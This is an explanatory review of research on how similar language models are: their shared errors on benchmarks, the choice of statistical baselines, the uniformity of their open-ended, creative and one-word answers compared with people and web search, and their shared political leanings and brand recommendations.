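*R̃*ᵢⱼ is the adjusted residual of model *j* on question *i*, and *ℓ* is the other model. This residual correlation is their measure of excess agreement. It is 1 if two models always do surprisingly well and surprisingly badly on the same questions, 0 if their surprising results are unrelated, and negative if one model tends to do surprisingly well where the other does surprisingly badly.

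Jo and colleagues applied this to a slightly different selection from the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues used, with 72 models and 14,042 questions from HELM and 451 models and 11,994 questions from Hugging Face. They compared four null models. Two were the baselines of Kim and colleagues and of Goel and colleagues. They simplified the Goel baseline to use each model's chosen answers because the probabilities were unavailable. The other two came from item response theory. One assumes all questions are equally difficult, and the other gives each question its own difficulty.

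When the item response model left out item difficulty, it gave slightly higher correlations than the two earlier baselines. When it included difficulty, the correlations shrank substantially on both leaderboards, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Jo and colleagues plot the correlations for pairs of language models but don't summarise the drop in a single number, so we can't say what share of the excess agreement remains.

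However, the correction left the ranking of model pairs by similarity relatively stable. Claims that one pair is more alike than another therefore depend less on the choice of null model than claims about how much models agree in total.

### What counts as a difficult question

A correction for difficulty may seem irrelevant to error agreement, because Kim and colleagues are concerned with which wrong answer the models choose, not how often they miss the same questions.

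Jo and colleagues deal with this by treating each answer option as a separate item. A model succeeds on an item if it chooses the right option or avoids a wrong one, so a wrong option that many models choose becomes a "difficult" item. (Scoring whole questions as right or wrong gave similar results.) This method allows some wrong options to be more tempting than others, which makes a large difference to how often independent models agree. If one wrong option on a four-option question attracts 75% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 12.5% each, two independent models that both miss the question will choose the same wrong option about 59% of the time, compared with 33% if they picked among the wrong options at random. The 59% figure is almost exactly the average that Kim and colleagues found on HELM.

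So tempting options alone could produce HELM's average error agreement, but an option may be tempting because the models share a source. A question writer may have included a trap that catches anyone who forgets to convert units, or every model may have trained on the same mistaken web page. The fitted model assigns both options the same high difficulty because it estimates difficulty only from how many language models chose them. Correcting for difficulty could therefore remove the evidence of a shared source, but an analysis without the correction will count every well-made trap as a sign of monoculture.

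Residual correlation can show that some models resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, but it can't show that the whole group is too similar. The fit sets each question's difficulty so that the predicted number of correct answers is close to the actual number. If 50 of 72 models get a question right, the predicted probabilities add up to about 50 and the residuals to about zero, so some models' positive residuals must offset other models' negative ones. However alike the models are, the residual correlation averaged over all pairs therefore has to be close to −1/(*m* − 1) for *m* models with similar-sized residuals, or about −0.014 for 72 models. The value isn't exact, partly because of the penalty on extreme values.

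### Any agreement can be explained away

Shared strengths, like question difficulty, are a legitimate reason for models to succeed and fail together. Some models may be good at maths and others at reading comprehension. Item response theory can account for this by giving each model several abilities instead of one, and each question a separate discrimination parameter for each ability.

Jo and colleagues increased the number of abilities in the null model step by step from 1 to 64. They let the software find whichever abilities fitted best, rather than labelling them as maths or reading. The predictions became more accurate at each step, and the residual correlations fell toward zero on both leaderboards. The gain in accuracy follows from the set-up, because a null model with more abilities can make every prediction that one with fewer can.

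They also prove, more generally, that for any pattern of agreement between any number of models, there is a null model under which the models are independent. The proof sorts questions by which models get them right. For the two models from earlier, the 1,000 questions fall into four types: 700 that both models get right, 100 that only Model 1 gets right, 100 that only Model 2 gets right, and 100 that both get wrong. Within each type, each model's result is certain, so knowing one model's result doesn't help predict the other's. The models are therefore independent, given the type of question. For *m* models, at most 2ᵐ types are needed.

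This null model predicts every answer perfectly, but it is useless because you can only find out a question's type by looking at the answers. The fit with 64 abilities comes close to this on HELM. It fits 65 numbers per question (64 discriminations and a difficulty) to the results of only 72 models, so it's unsurprising that little correlation was left. On Hugging Face, it fits 65 numbers to 451 results per question, which makes the decline in correlation there more informative.

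A standard safeguard against this kind of memorising is to hide some of the answers during fitting and test whether the null model predicts them. That would rule out the useless null model with its four types of question. It wouldn't settle whether to discount agreement that difficulty explains, because a null model that includes difficulty will predict hidden answers better than one that doesn't, whatever made the questions difficult.

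Data can't settle which null model to use, so the choice has to rest on a theory of which causes of agreement are acceptable. That depends on the purpose of the comparison. A person deciding whether to consult three assistants instead of one wants to know how often all three will be wrong together, whether or not the questions are hard, so the accuracy-only baseline suits them well. A person who suspects that two companies trained on the same data should discount shared errors on hard questions, since the two models would have failed on many of them even with different data. Jo and colleagues ask researchers to justify their choice of null model, and they warn against using its subjectivity to dismiss real risks of models failing together.

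Some researchers use people instead of a null model as the baseline. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares agreement among models with agreement among human readers on the same scale. An earlier study used a reliability coefficient for the models and a rank correlation for the people, so its two figures weren't comparable. A human baseline is easy to understand, but as Jo and colleagues point out, researchers still have to choose which people to compare with and what kind of diversity to expect of them.

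### A uniform group hides its own uniformity

After choosing a null model, an analyst still has to decide which language models to include, and this choice can change the measured correlations. Jo and colleagues first fit the item response model to only OpenAI's models on HELM. These models probably share much of their design and training data, so one would expect a high residual correlation, but the researchers found almost none. They then added models from other developers, refitting several times until they had included all of HELM, and the correlations among OpenAI's models rose.

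If the fit included only ten copies of a single model, then on each question either all ten would be right or all ten would be wrong. The fit would rate some questions as extremely easy and the others as extremely hard, and it would predict nearly every answer correctly. The residuals would be close to zero, with nothing left to correlate, even though the models are identical. Adding ten different models that got many of the "extremely hard" questions right would lower the estimated difficulty of those questions. The ten copies would then all do worse than predicted on them, and their residuals would correlate.

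The estimated difficulties changed in this way. With only OpenAI's models in the data, many questions appeared very easy or very hard. The difficulties became more evenly spread as other models were added. The running shoes from the start of this report are a similar case. If five assistants all recommend Brand B, the choice looks obvious, and only an assistant that recommends Brand C could show that it isn't.

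The researchers repeated the test in a more controlled setting. They trained simple prediction programs to guess from demographic data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They began with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and again found little correlation. When they added logistic regression models, which weigh the same data in a single formula, and small neural networks, the correlation among the random forests went up.

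Their last step was to add 25 artificial models that were right at random, with an average accuracy of about 70%. For these models, every person is equally hard to classify. The inferred correlation among the random forests increased further, although the random forests had not changed, so it is risky to treat the highest figure as the true one. With enough artificial models, the fit would treat everyone as about equally hard to classify, and the analysis would return to the accuracy-only baseline. A diverse comparison group improves the measurement, but adding models that are right at random can inflate the result.

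Another theorem shows why a uniform group gives unstable results. Jo and colleagues define a number *h* that measures how varied the models and questions are, in whichever respect they vary least. If two sets of estimated abilities and difficulties give nearly the same predictions, the distance between the sets is at most proportional to 1/√*h*, so quadrupling *h* halves this limit. When *h* is close to zero, very different difficulty estimates can fit the data almost equally well and lead to very different conclusions about excess agreement.

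The problem also affects how we judge decisions about people. If all the programs in a study predict that someone has a low income, the person may be an obvious case, or the programs may be alike. Jo and colleagues note that people who look like obvious cases when similar programs are compared may no longer look obvious when different programs are added.

### What the two leaderboards show

Jo and colleagues also used the item response model to look for structure in the data. They estimated two abilities for each language model and plotted the models as points, so that models with similar strengths lay close together.

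On HELM, the points fell roughly along a single line that followed overall accuracy, with little other structure. The models may be independent apart from their ability and the difficulty of the questions. Because of the population problem, they could also be so similar that the fit counted their similarity as difficulty. Jo and colleagues suggest that HELM's models are less varied because most are proprietary and probably share training pipelines. Outsiders can't easily check this, and HELM also includes openly released models such as Meta's Llama. The HELM data therefore don't settle whether the models are independent or uniformly alike.

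The Hugging Face models formed distinct clusters that had little to do with accuracy. The clusters seemed to follow who had contributed the models and how they had developed them. The researchers also considered whether the clusters reflected specialisation in areas such as maths or reading, but the models' scores on different types of question didn't support this. The clusters are the clearest evidence in the paper of similarity that ability and difficulty don't explain, and they fit with the effects of company and architecture that Kim and colleagues found on this leaderboard. They are limited evidence about competing developers, however, because a contributor's models may resemble each other only because they come from the same parent model.

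### Similar, but not identical

Fairness researchers worry about both monoculture and its opposite, model multiplicity, in which many models are about equally accurate but make different decisions about the same people. An applicant might then be rejected only because the employer happened to choose one model over another that was just as good. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested both concerns on 50 language models, including commercial models and open ones with 1 billion to 141 billion parameters, using six prediction tasks and four variations of the prompt.

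There was some support for each concern, and neither dominated. The models did resemble each other, but they rarely all shut out the same person.

How often two models disagree depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose that on a yes-or-no task, one model is correct for 80% of people and another for 75%. They disagree about a person whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If the weaker model makes all the stronger one's mistakes plus a few of its own, they disagree about 5% of people. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree about 35%, and if they never make the same mistake, 45%. Models can therefore be substantially similar and still have substantial arbitrary differences. The example's five-point accuracy gap is the largest the study's public code allows, since socialfoundations' *Monoculture and Multiplicity* on GitHub selects models whose accuracy is within five percentage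 points of the best. Without such a filter, many disagreements would reflect a bad model's mistakes.

The more models a person can try, the less likely they are to be rejected by all of them. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of accepting an applicant, independently of the others. Five models would all reject that applicant 59% of the time, but fifty would all do so only 0.5% of the time. A finding that few people are rejected by every model in a large collection is therefore less reassuring for someone whose potential employers use only two or three of them.

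Gorecki and Hardt also found that changing the prompt made a single model's predictions somewhat more varied. In one of the code's example tasks, the model predicts income from a prompt that lists ten facts about a person, such as age, schooling and occupation, and the user can change the facts' format and order. Two employers who use the same model but present applicants' details differently may therefore not reject exactly the same people.

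## How alike models are on questions with no right answer

A request for a slogan, a poem or a name for a cat has no right answer, so researchers can't count shared mistakes. Instead, they compare the answers with one another or with what people write. They also have to distinguish repetition by one model, which may give much the same slogan however often someone asks, from similarity between models, where those from different companies may give the same slogan.

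Suppose five assistants each write ten slogans for a bakery. If each assistant writes one slogan ten times, and no two assistants share a slogan, every model repeats itself but the models differ from each other. If all five pick at random from the same list of ten slogans, no model is especially repetitive, but it makes no difference which one the baker uses. Both cases produce many duplicates among the fifty slogans, so duplicates alone don't show whether models repeat themselves or resemble each other.

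### What an embedding score measures

Two slogans or metaphors rarely match word for word, so most studies use embedding similarity. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score for two lists *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

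A score of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that the texts have little in common.

The similarity score depends on topic, vocabulary, length and format as well as the idea. One assistant might write "For a beginner I'd suggest Brand B, which has good cushioning", and another might write the same sentence about Brand C. The two texts would score as very similar even though they recommend different shoes. A similarity of 0.8 therefore means little until we know how high two different answers to the same question normally score.

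### Fifty metaphors for time

In the best-known study of this kind, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real user requests to chatbots that allow many good answers. They sent each model 100 of these requests, 50 times each, and compared the embeddings of the answers.

For a sample of the requests, 25 annotators rated each answer or compared pairs of answers. Their frequent disagreement about which was better confirmed that the requests were open-ended. Automatic judges, including the reward models that developers use to score answers during training, matched the human ratings less closely when people thought the answers were about equally good.

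Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. A single model's answers to the same request were also similar, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

The study's most famous example is the request "Write a metaphor involving time". Twenty-five models each answered it 50 times, and the researchers plotted all 1,250 answers on a two-dimensional map. The paper reported "just two primary clusters", one around the idea that time is a river and the other that time is a weaver.

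The researchers also measured similarity between models more directly. For each request, they took the 50 most similar answers out of the 1,250 and counted how many models had produced them. If no two models gave similar answers, all 50 would come from one model. On average they came from about eight, though some of those eight may be from the same company.

### The re-analysis

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked these results in two ways in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time and eleven other topics, 50 times per topic. They also privately obtained the original answers of 43 openly released models from Jiang and colleagues.

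Their first objection is that the two-dimensional map kept only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings of the new answers, so its two blobs could contain many separate groups. Three clustering methods, applied to the full embeddings, all found more than two groups for every topic.

A more telling test used an Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, instead of embeddings to label what each of the 750 new metaphors compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. There were also many rarer images, such as glaciers, candles and calligraphers. In the 43 models' original answers, labelled the same way, a river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The river was therefore the one dominant metaphor, and weaving ranked below second place in both sets.

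The percentages add up to more than 100 because 132 of the 750 answers offered a menu of several metaphors. Most of the tail comes from these menus, and five of the 15 models wrote most of them. To summarise how varied the answers are, Schaeffer and colleagues use the effective number of metaphors,

$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of metaphor *i*. Two equally common metaphors give a *D* of 2, while a 90–10 split gives about 1.4. *D* was 6.23 for all the answers but only 1.86 for the 617 that committed to a single metaphor, and 85.1% of those chose a river.

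The re-analysis corrects the description of the answers more than the conclusion that models answer alike, since one dominant metaphor is, if anything, more uniform than two. A few repetitive models can't account for that dominance. If 604 of 750 answers mention a river, at least ten of the 15 models must have mentioned one in more than half of their answers. By the same arithmetic, at least 35 of the 43 models in the original data must have done so too.

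Time as a topic exaggerates the effect, however. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their twelve topics before collecting any answers. Among those topics, time ranked first for how alike a single model's answers were, and third when they pooled the answers of all the models.

The metaphor of time as a river is also very old, going back at least to Heraclitus. If most people would also say "river" when asked for a metaphor about time, then the models are reproducing a human habit. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from online participants but didn't use them, because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

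### How similar different ideas look

The other main objection is that the baseline is too low. Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity of answers to the same request with that of answers to unrelated requests. Answers to the same request will be more alike whoever writes them, because they share a topic. Two people who write about time will use words like "hours" and "pass" even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief.

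Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to know how similar two answers to the same request are when their ideas differ. They sorted the 43 models' original answers by idea in two ways. For 50 requests, a clustering program sorted the answers into groups, and the researchers compared answers from different groups. For 15 requests, a language model read 100 answers to each request and assigned each answer a core idea.

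| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated requests | about 0.11 | almost none | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas by label | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| All pairs for the same request, as Jiang and colleagues reported | no data | 81% | 61.2% |

Different ideas therefore look very similar when they answer the same request. The 71% to 82% similarity that Jiang and colleagues reported between models is less striking given these medians. Responses from two models at the low end of that range are about as similar as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, though those at the upper end are clearly more similar. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of requests.

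Some of the effect survives the stricter baseline. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs scored above the 0.8 threshold, which is 1.9 times the rate for pairs from different clusters (about 32%) and 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different labels (about 20%). We can use these rates to estimate how often the answers share an idea. If every pair with the same idea scores above 0.8, and 20% of pairs with different ideas do too, then about half of all pairs must share an idea. Using 32% instead gives about 43%. The true share is higher if some pairs with the same idea score below 0.8, as they surely do.

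This still doesn't measure how alike different companies' models are. The 61.2% comes from a test of min-p, a method of choosing words that its inventors say increases variety, and it appears to describe how similar one model's answers are to each other. The baseline pairs came from a pool of many models. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that any shared writing style would raise their baseline, so the real gap between ideas and wording could be larger than it looks.

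The 50 closest answers came from about eight models. If the models were interchangeable, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to the count expected if the models shared nothing, but no one knows what the count would be for 25 people who each wrote 50 answers.

In October 2026, after the critique appeared, Jiang and colleagues released a revised paper. It describes "two visually prominent regions" on the map of metaphors instead of two clusters. It now says that the comparison with unrelated requests isn't a matched baseline, and it calls less strongly for developers to fix the problem in training. It still describes a "pronounced" hivemind effect and gives only the lower end of the scale for the count of eight.

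The call for changes in training had been based on the finding that min-p did not make answers much more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request instead, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. This raised a measure of variety within each model by 66%. One measure of the difference between models rose by only 26%, and another did not rise. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly either. A user can therefore get one model to vary its wording more easily than they can make two companies' models differ.

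### Counting single words

An easier way to avoid the embedding problem is to ask for answers so short that they either match or don't. If models are asked to name a tree, "oak" matches "oak" and doesn't match "elm", so no program has to judge how similar the answers are. Tone and format can't inflate the score because a single word has neither. But we can't learn from one-word answers how alike the models' essays or advice would be.

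In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 44 models 31 requests with no right answer, four times each, in July 2026. Thirty asked for an example from a category, as in "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The other was "Pick a word." Of the 174 valid replies to that request, 71 (41%) were "serendipity" and 16 were "apple", the next most common answer. In seven categories, more than 80% of answers were the same word, including "hammer" for a tool and "oak" for a tree, each with 94%. Answers varied more in categories where no example stands out, such as gemstones, where the most common answer made up only 26%.

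Word frequency explains only some of the agreement. If models had chosen answers in proportion to how often the words occur, the leading answer would have taken about 12%, compared with 63% in the census. "Orange" appeared only once among 176 fruits, and the United States once among 174 countries, although both are very common in text. Parikh suggests that models avoid answers with any complication, such as a fruit that is also a colour.

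To compare individual models, Parikh calculated how surprising each model's answers are, given everyone else's:

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{count}(a) + 1}{N + V}$$

Here count(*a*) is the number of times the other models gave answer *a*, *N* is the total number of their answers, and *V* is the number of distinct answers. Adding 1 keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. If the other models gave 172 answers when asked to name a condiment, 134 of them "ketchup", and there are eight distinct answers, then "ketchup" scores 0.4 bits and a condiment that no other model named scores 7.5. Each extra bit means an answer is half as likely among the other models.

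Average scores ran from 1.05 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 3.21 for Hermes 4 70B, which its developers tuned for a distinctive persona. Models from leading American companies averaged 1.72 and those from Chinese companies 1.68, so the companies' locations and data sources evidently made little difference to how conventional the answers were. Scores differed more between models from the same company. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1.71, compared with 1.05 for Sonnet 5 from the same generation, and OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models ranged from 1.52 to 2.02.

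A model can score as unusual because it has a stable preference that differs from the usual one, or because its answers are more random. Fable 5, for example, named gouda as a cheese every time, while the usual answer is "cheddar". WizardLM-2's answers were more random. When Parikh set the temperature to zero, which should make a model give its most probable answer, WizardLM-2's score fell by 2.11 bits and it became the most conventional model of all. Its apparent originality had come from random sampling. This test can't separate the two explanations for every model, because many services ignore the temperature setting, including those for all the Claude models.

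Models that avoid the most popular answer usually agree on the second most popular. In the July census, 95% of the condiment answers other than ketchup were mustard. Asking for something unusual didn't make answers much more varied. When Parikh asked for "an unusual fruit", 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

Parikh expanded the census to 105 models and 96 requests by October 2026, with eight answers per model, and "serendipity" rose to 46%. No single pair of models shared significantly more rare answers than their general habits predicted, but 96 one-word answers are too few to detect much in any one pair. The evidence for resemblance within families was clearer. For 56 of the 93 models with at least one relative on the panel, the model with the most similar rare answers was a relative. If relatives shared only a general tendency to give rare answers, and not the particular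 answers, the expected number would be 43. Company or family therefore has some effect, but it is much smaller than the likeness that all the models share.

### Compared with people

Many people would also say "oak", so none of this shows that models are more alike than people are. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave the same three creativity tests to models and to 102 people recruited online. One test was to list unusual uses for an object such as a fork. Another was to start with a word such as "snow" and write a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. The third was to name ten words as unrelated to each other as possible.

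The researchers tested 22 models but used only seven for the main comparison, each from a different developer. Every score compares the answers of two different respondents, so a model's tendency to repeat itself can't affect it. This tests the similarity between different companies' models more directly than pooling repeated answers would. The researchers embedded each respondent's whole list and calculated the distance between lists as 1 minus their similarity, so a low number means the lists are similar.

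| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |
| Uses for an object, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |

On every test, models' answers were more alike than people's. On a standard measure of originality, individual models scored slightly higher than people on two tests and slightly lower on the third. A baker who asks one model for a slogan might get a good one, and the similarity would show only when bakers compared their slogans.

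Because these scores rely on embeddings, some of the gap could come from style. Wenger and Kenett reworded the request until the models' phrases were about as short as people's, and separately compared only one-word uses. The gap shrank from 0.28 to 0.14 but didn't disappear. The tests with chains of words and unrelated words have a fixed format, so models can't look alike there just because they all write in full sentences. The models' lists also had far more words in common than people's did.

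The tiny reported *p*-values exaggerate the certainty because seven models make only 21 overlapping pairs. Kim and colleagues' standard errors had the same problem. The effect is still large, at 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations. People who take paid online surveys may use a chatbot to answer them, which would make their answers more alike and shrink the gap between people and models. The researchers therefore compared their participants' answers with those that earlier studies had collected in person, and found similar variety.

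Five of Meta's Llama models differed from one another about as much as models from different developers did, with average distances of 0.441 and 0.445, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of sharing a developer. Creativity instructions that told the models to be as bold as possible and promised $200 for the highest score raised the average distance between them from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 between people.

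Parikh's census allows a similar comparison without embeddings. Psychologists asked American students to list members of categories such as trees and fruits, and published how often each word came first. In 20 categories that both sources cover, the models' most common answer made up 69% of their answers on average, while the students' most common first answer made up 36%. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. "Oak" accounted for 95% of the models' answers for trees and 31% of the students' first answers.

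Each model answered eight times and each student once, so models repeating their own answers could account for some of the similarity. Parikh removed this effect by giving each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in each of the 14 categories with full human data, which leaves only similarity between models. The leading answer then took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students.

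At least one student had also given the answer in 92% of the models' votes, but the models' favourite was the students' favourite in only 5 of the 14 categories. So a model doesn't simply answer like a typical person, or at least not like a typical American student of about 2004, when psychologists collected these lists. A more varied group of people would probably have given more varied answers. The procedures also differed, because the students listed as many examples as they could, while each model gave one word.

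### Compared with a web search

People now often ask an assistant about topics they would once have looked up. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) studied how many different claims a model makes about a topic. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop.

Another model broke the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims. Software then grouped claims that imply each other, so that "the Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Wall came down" count as one. The researchers measured variety as an effective number, using the same formula Schaeffer and colleagues used for metaphors.

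The researchers also corrected for sample size, because a varied source keeps producing new claims for longer. The same number of claims would cover nearly everything from a narrow source but only part of a varied one. So they estimated what proportion of each source's output their sample covered and trimmed the larger samples until the coverage matched.

The reference for each topic was up to 40 web pages from a Google search. These pages contained an effective 3,110 claims per topic on average, 18.7% more than the 2,621 from GPT-5, the most varied model. The true gap is probably larger, because the search results had low coverage and the correction couldn't fully make up for it. Models gave considerably more varied answers when they read search results first. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones.

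Unlike the Hivemind study, this one measures each model's range separately and doesn't compare different models' claims. Two models could each make 2,000 claims about the Berlin Wall with hardly any in common, or they could make exactly the same 2,000. Someone who consulted several companies' assistants would learn much of what a web search offers in the first case, but no more than one assistant provides in the second. The web pages also come from many authors, so it's not very surprising that they make a wider range of claims than a single model.

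Whether things are getting better or worse depends on what is measured. Wright and colleagues found that newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, with GPT-5 among those that improved most. Parikh found that OpenAI's newer models tended to give more conventional one-word answers than its older ones. Both can be true, because a model may know and mention more about the Berlin Wall than its predecessor while also being more likely to give the common answer "oak". Parikh's trend appears in only four of the six companies' model lines and reverses in Anthropic's latest generation.

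To examine what kind of information models leave out, Wright and colleagues compared models' claims about topics tied to particular countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English articles significantly better in five of eight countries and the local articles significantly better in none. A person who asks in English about a Brazilian president is thus likely to get the version found in English-language sources.

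Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, argue that neither the Hivemind study nor the comparison with web search shows which perspectives survive when answers become more alike. They asked models for solutions to climate change, sorted the replies into 48 topics and recorded which topics became more or less frequent. They compared each model with its own version before post-training, rather than with people or the web. This is inexpensive and allows identical prompts, and they consider it cautious because a base model has already lost some of the variety in human writing. For the same reason, the method can't detect narrowing caused by pretraining. If eight companies' base models all favoured solar panels already, each assistant would appear to have changed very little.

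## How far models share opinions and recommendations

People ask assistants whether taxes should rise, what to study and which payment service an online shop should use. These questions have no answer key, but large surveys record what people think about political and moral ones, so researchers can give models the same questionnaires and compare their answers with people's.

### Political and moral questionnaires

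In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, and most tests placed most of the models left of centre. Studies of OpenAI's ChatGPT alone also found that its answers leaned left. According to the literature review in *POW* (2025), one study found that ChatGPT's answers matched the Green parties in Germany and the Netherlands, and another found that they favoured the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and Labour in the United Kingdom.

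Most of this evidence came from American companies' models, so the lean might have been particular to them. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, which measures how much weight people give to values such as loyalty and authority, and the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions. The study compared the models' answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. On both questionnaires, all 20 models answered more like the Americans. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, reduced this tendency only slightly.

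Two models can both answer more like Americans than like Chinese people and still differ widely from each other. Suppose the average American answers 7 on a ten-point scale and the average Chinese person answers 3. A model that answers 5.5 and one that answers 10 are both closer to the American average, yet they are further apart than the two countries are. The result shows that the models lean in the same direction, but it is weaker evidence of how similar they are to one another.

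Chen and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), had models predict votes on matters that the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments had already decided. The models consistently took left-leaning or centrist positions and were biased against right-conservative parties in all the languages tested.

Models from different developers differ in their political leanings. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how closely four models aligned with left-wing and right-wing reporting. Google's Gemini had a statistically significant lean to the right, while OpenAI's GPT leaned furthest left. The same study found that one of the four, unlike the others, disagreed with the United States and agreed with China, North Korea and Vietnam. The review in *POW* also mentions a 2024 comparison in which Chinese models for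 foreign users differed from those for users at home. One company's models can therefore give different opinions, and a survey that includes only the international version would miss those of the domestic one.

### Answers that depend on the order of the options

All these results depend on the assumption that a model's answer to a survey question expresses something like an opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) challenged this in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave about forty models multiple-choice questions from a US Census Bureau survey and found that the order and labels of the options largely determined the answers. For example, models favoured whichever option was labelled A. When the researchers put the options in random order, each option received about the same share of answers, whatever the model's size or training data.

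Models that all tend to choose the first option can appear to share an opinion. If five models each choose the first option 70% of the time, and "strongly agree" always comes first, all five appear to hold the same strong view. Shuffling the options removes this effect because "strongly agree" then comes first only as often as any other option.

Near-random answers can also make a model seem to resemble a particular group of people. Suppose one group splits 40–30–30 on a question with three options and another splits 80–10–10. A model that picks at random splits roughly 33–33–33, which is much closer to the first group's split. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models tended to look most like whichever group's answers were most evenly spread.

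This could matter for the comparison of Chinese and American models. If Americans' answers to the two questionnaires are more evenly spread than Chinese people's, 20 models with no stable values would all look American. Their answers would also change little when the questions were asked in Chinese, as the researchers observed. If the models kept their answers when the options were reordered, that would rule out this explanation.

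The parliamentary votes are harder to explain as noise. A model that voted at random would agree with every party about half the time, so it wouldn't consistently disfavour the right. However, a model that tends to vote yes would appear closer to the parties that vote yes most often.

Newer models still react to the order of options. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites work from 2025 and 2026 in which systems changed their preferred item when the candidates were reordered. But once researchers correct for order, newer models' choices are no longer close to random, at least between brands. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) gave models short lists of brands in both orders and averaged the results. Given the brand that most models recommend and the one that most models name first, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose the recommended brand 79% of the time, compared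 with 50% for random picking. This doesn't show that newer models have stable political opinions, since a preference between browsers may be firmer than one between tax policies.

Open-ended answers avoid the problem of option order but still depend on the prompt. The *POW* review describes a study that gave six models the Political Compass Test, a widely used online questionnaire, with 420 variations of the prompt to simulate different kinds of people. The models' political leanings shifted with the person described, but their justifications kept repeating the same stock phrases. A model's way of arguing may therefore be more consistent than its position.

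### The same advice from 65 models

In late 2026, Cody Collier put open-ended everyday questions about what to buy, read or study to 65 models from 30 companies and collected 127,918 answers. Neely (2026), in *When every AI model gives the same advice*, reports that 73% of answers to a question about which book will change your life named Viktor Frankl's *Man's Search for Meaning*. Computer science made up 90% of the answers about what to study. Of the answers that named somewhere to put $10,000, 98% named an index fund.

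As with the river metaphor, a few repetitive models can't have produced this result. If all 65 models answered equally often, at least 52 must have recommended computer science more than half the time.

The agreement on index funds is the least surprising of the three results. They are standard advice for someone with a lump sum and no other details, so human financial advisers might also agree on them. The 98% also leaves out any reply that didn't name an investment, such as one that first asked about the person's debts. People agree much less about the best subject to study or the most life-changing book, so the models' agreement on those two questions is better evidence of a shared habit.

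When told to avoid the obvious answer, the models all gave the same second answer, much as in Parikh's One-Word Census. According to Neely, the advice did change when the models were given specific details about the person's situation or a random number to choose with.

Collier's experiment is one person's work and hasn't been peer reviewed, although an independent recount of his published data found the same pattern with slightly different figures. He queried the models through their APIs, the interfaces that programmers use, without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) or memory of earlier conversations. The finished products usually have a system prompt, and some remember the user, so their answers may be less uniform.

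### Naming a brand and recommending one

Parikh's study of brands is a useful check on Collier's results because it used 102 models and a wider range of questions. In 42 product categories, from airlines to web browsers, he asked each model to name a brand, choose one and recommend one. He also asked for a recommendation and followed it with "Which one would you pick?"

| Question | Categories in which the models' most common brand changed | Answers that matched what the same model usually named |
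|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 0 of 42 | 89% |
| Choose a brand | 6 of 42 | 73% |
| Recommend a brand | 16 of 42 | 57% |
| Recommend, then pick | 26 of 42 | 31% |

When Parikh asked the models to name a running shoe, they said Nike, but when asked to pick one, they chose Brooks. They also switched from Chrome to Firefox, from Delta to Singapore Airlines and from WhatsApp to Signal. Most models made these switches together. The most common brand made up 76% of the answers when Parikh asked for a name, and between 60% and 69% with the other wordings. This fits Collier's finding that a different request can move all the models to another shared answer.

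If the models simply recommended the brand named most often in their training text, they would choose Nike rather than Brooks. They must have learned that people giving advice name different brands from people who merely mention shoes, or a later stage of training must have changed their choice. Parikh compared the models only with one another, so his figures don't show whether running coaches would also choose Brooks.

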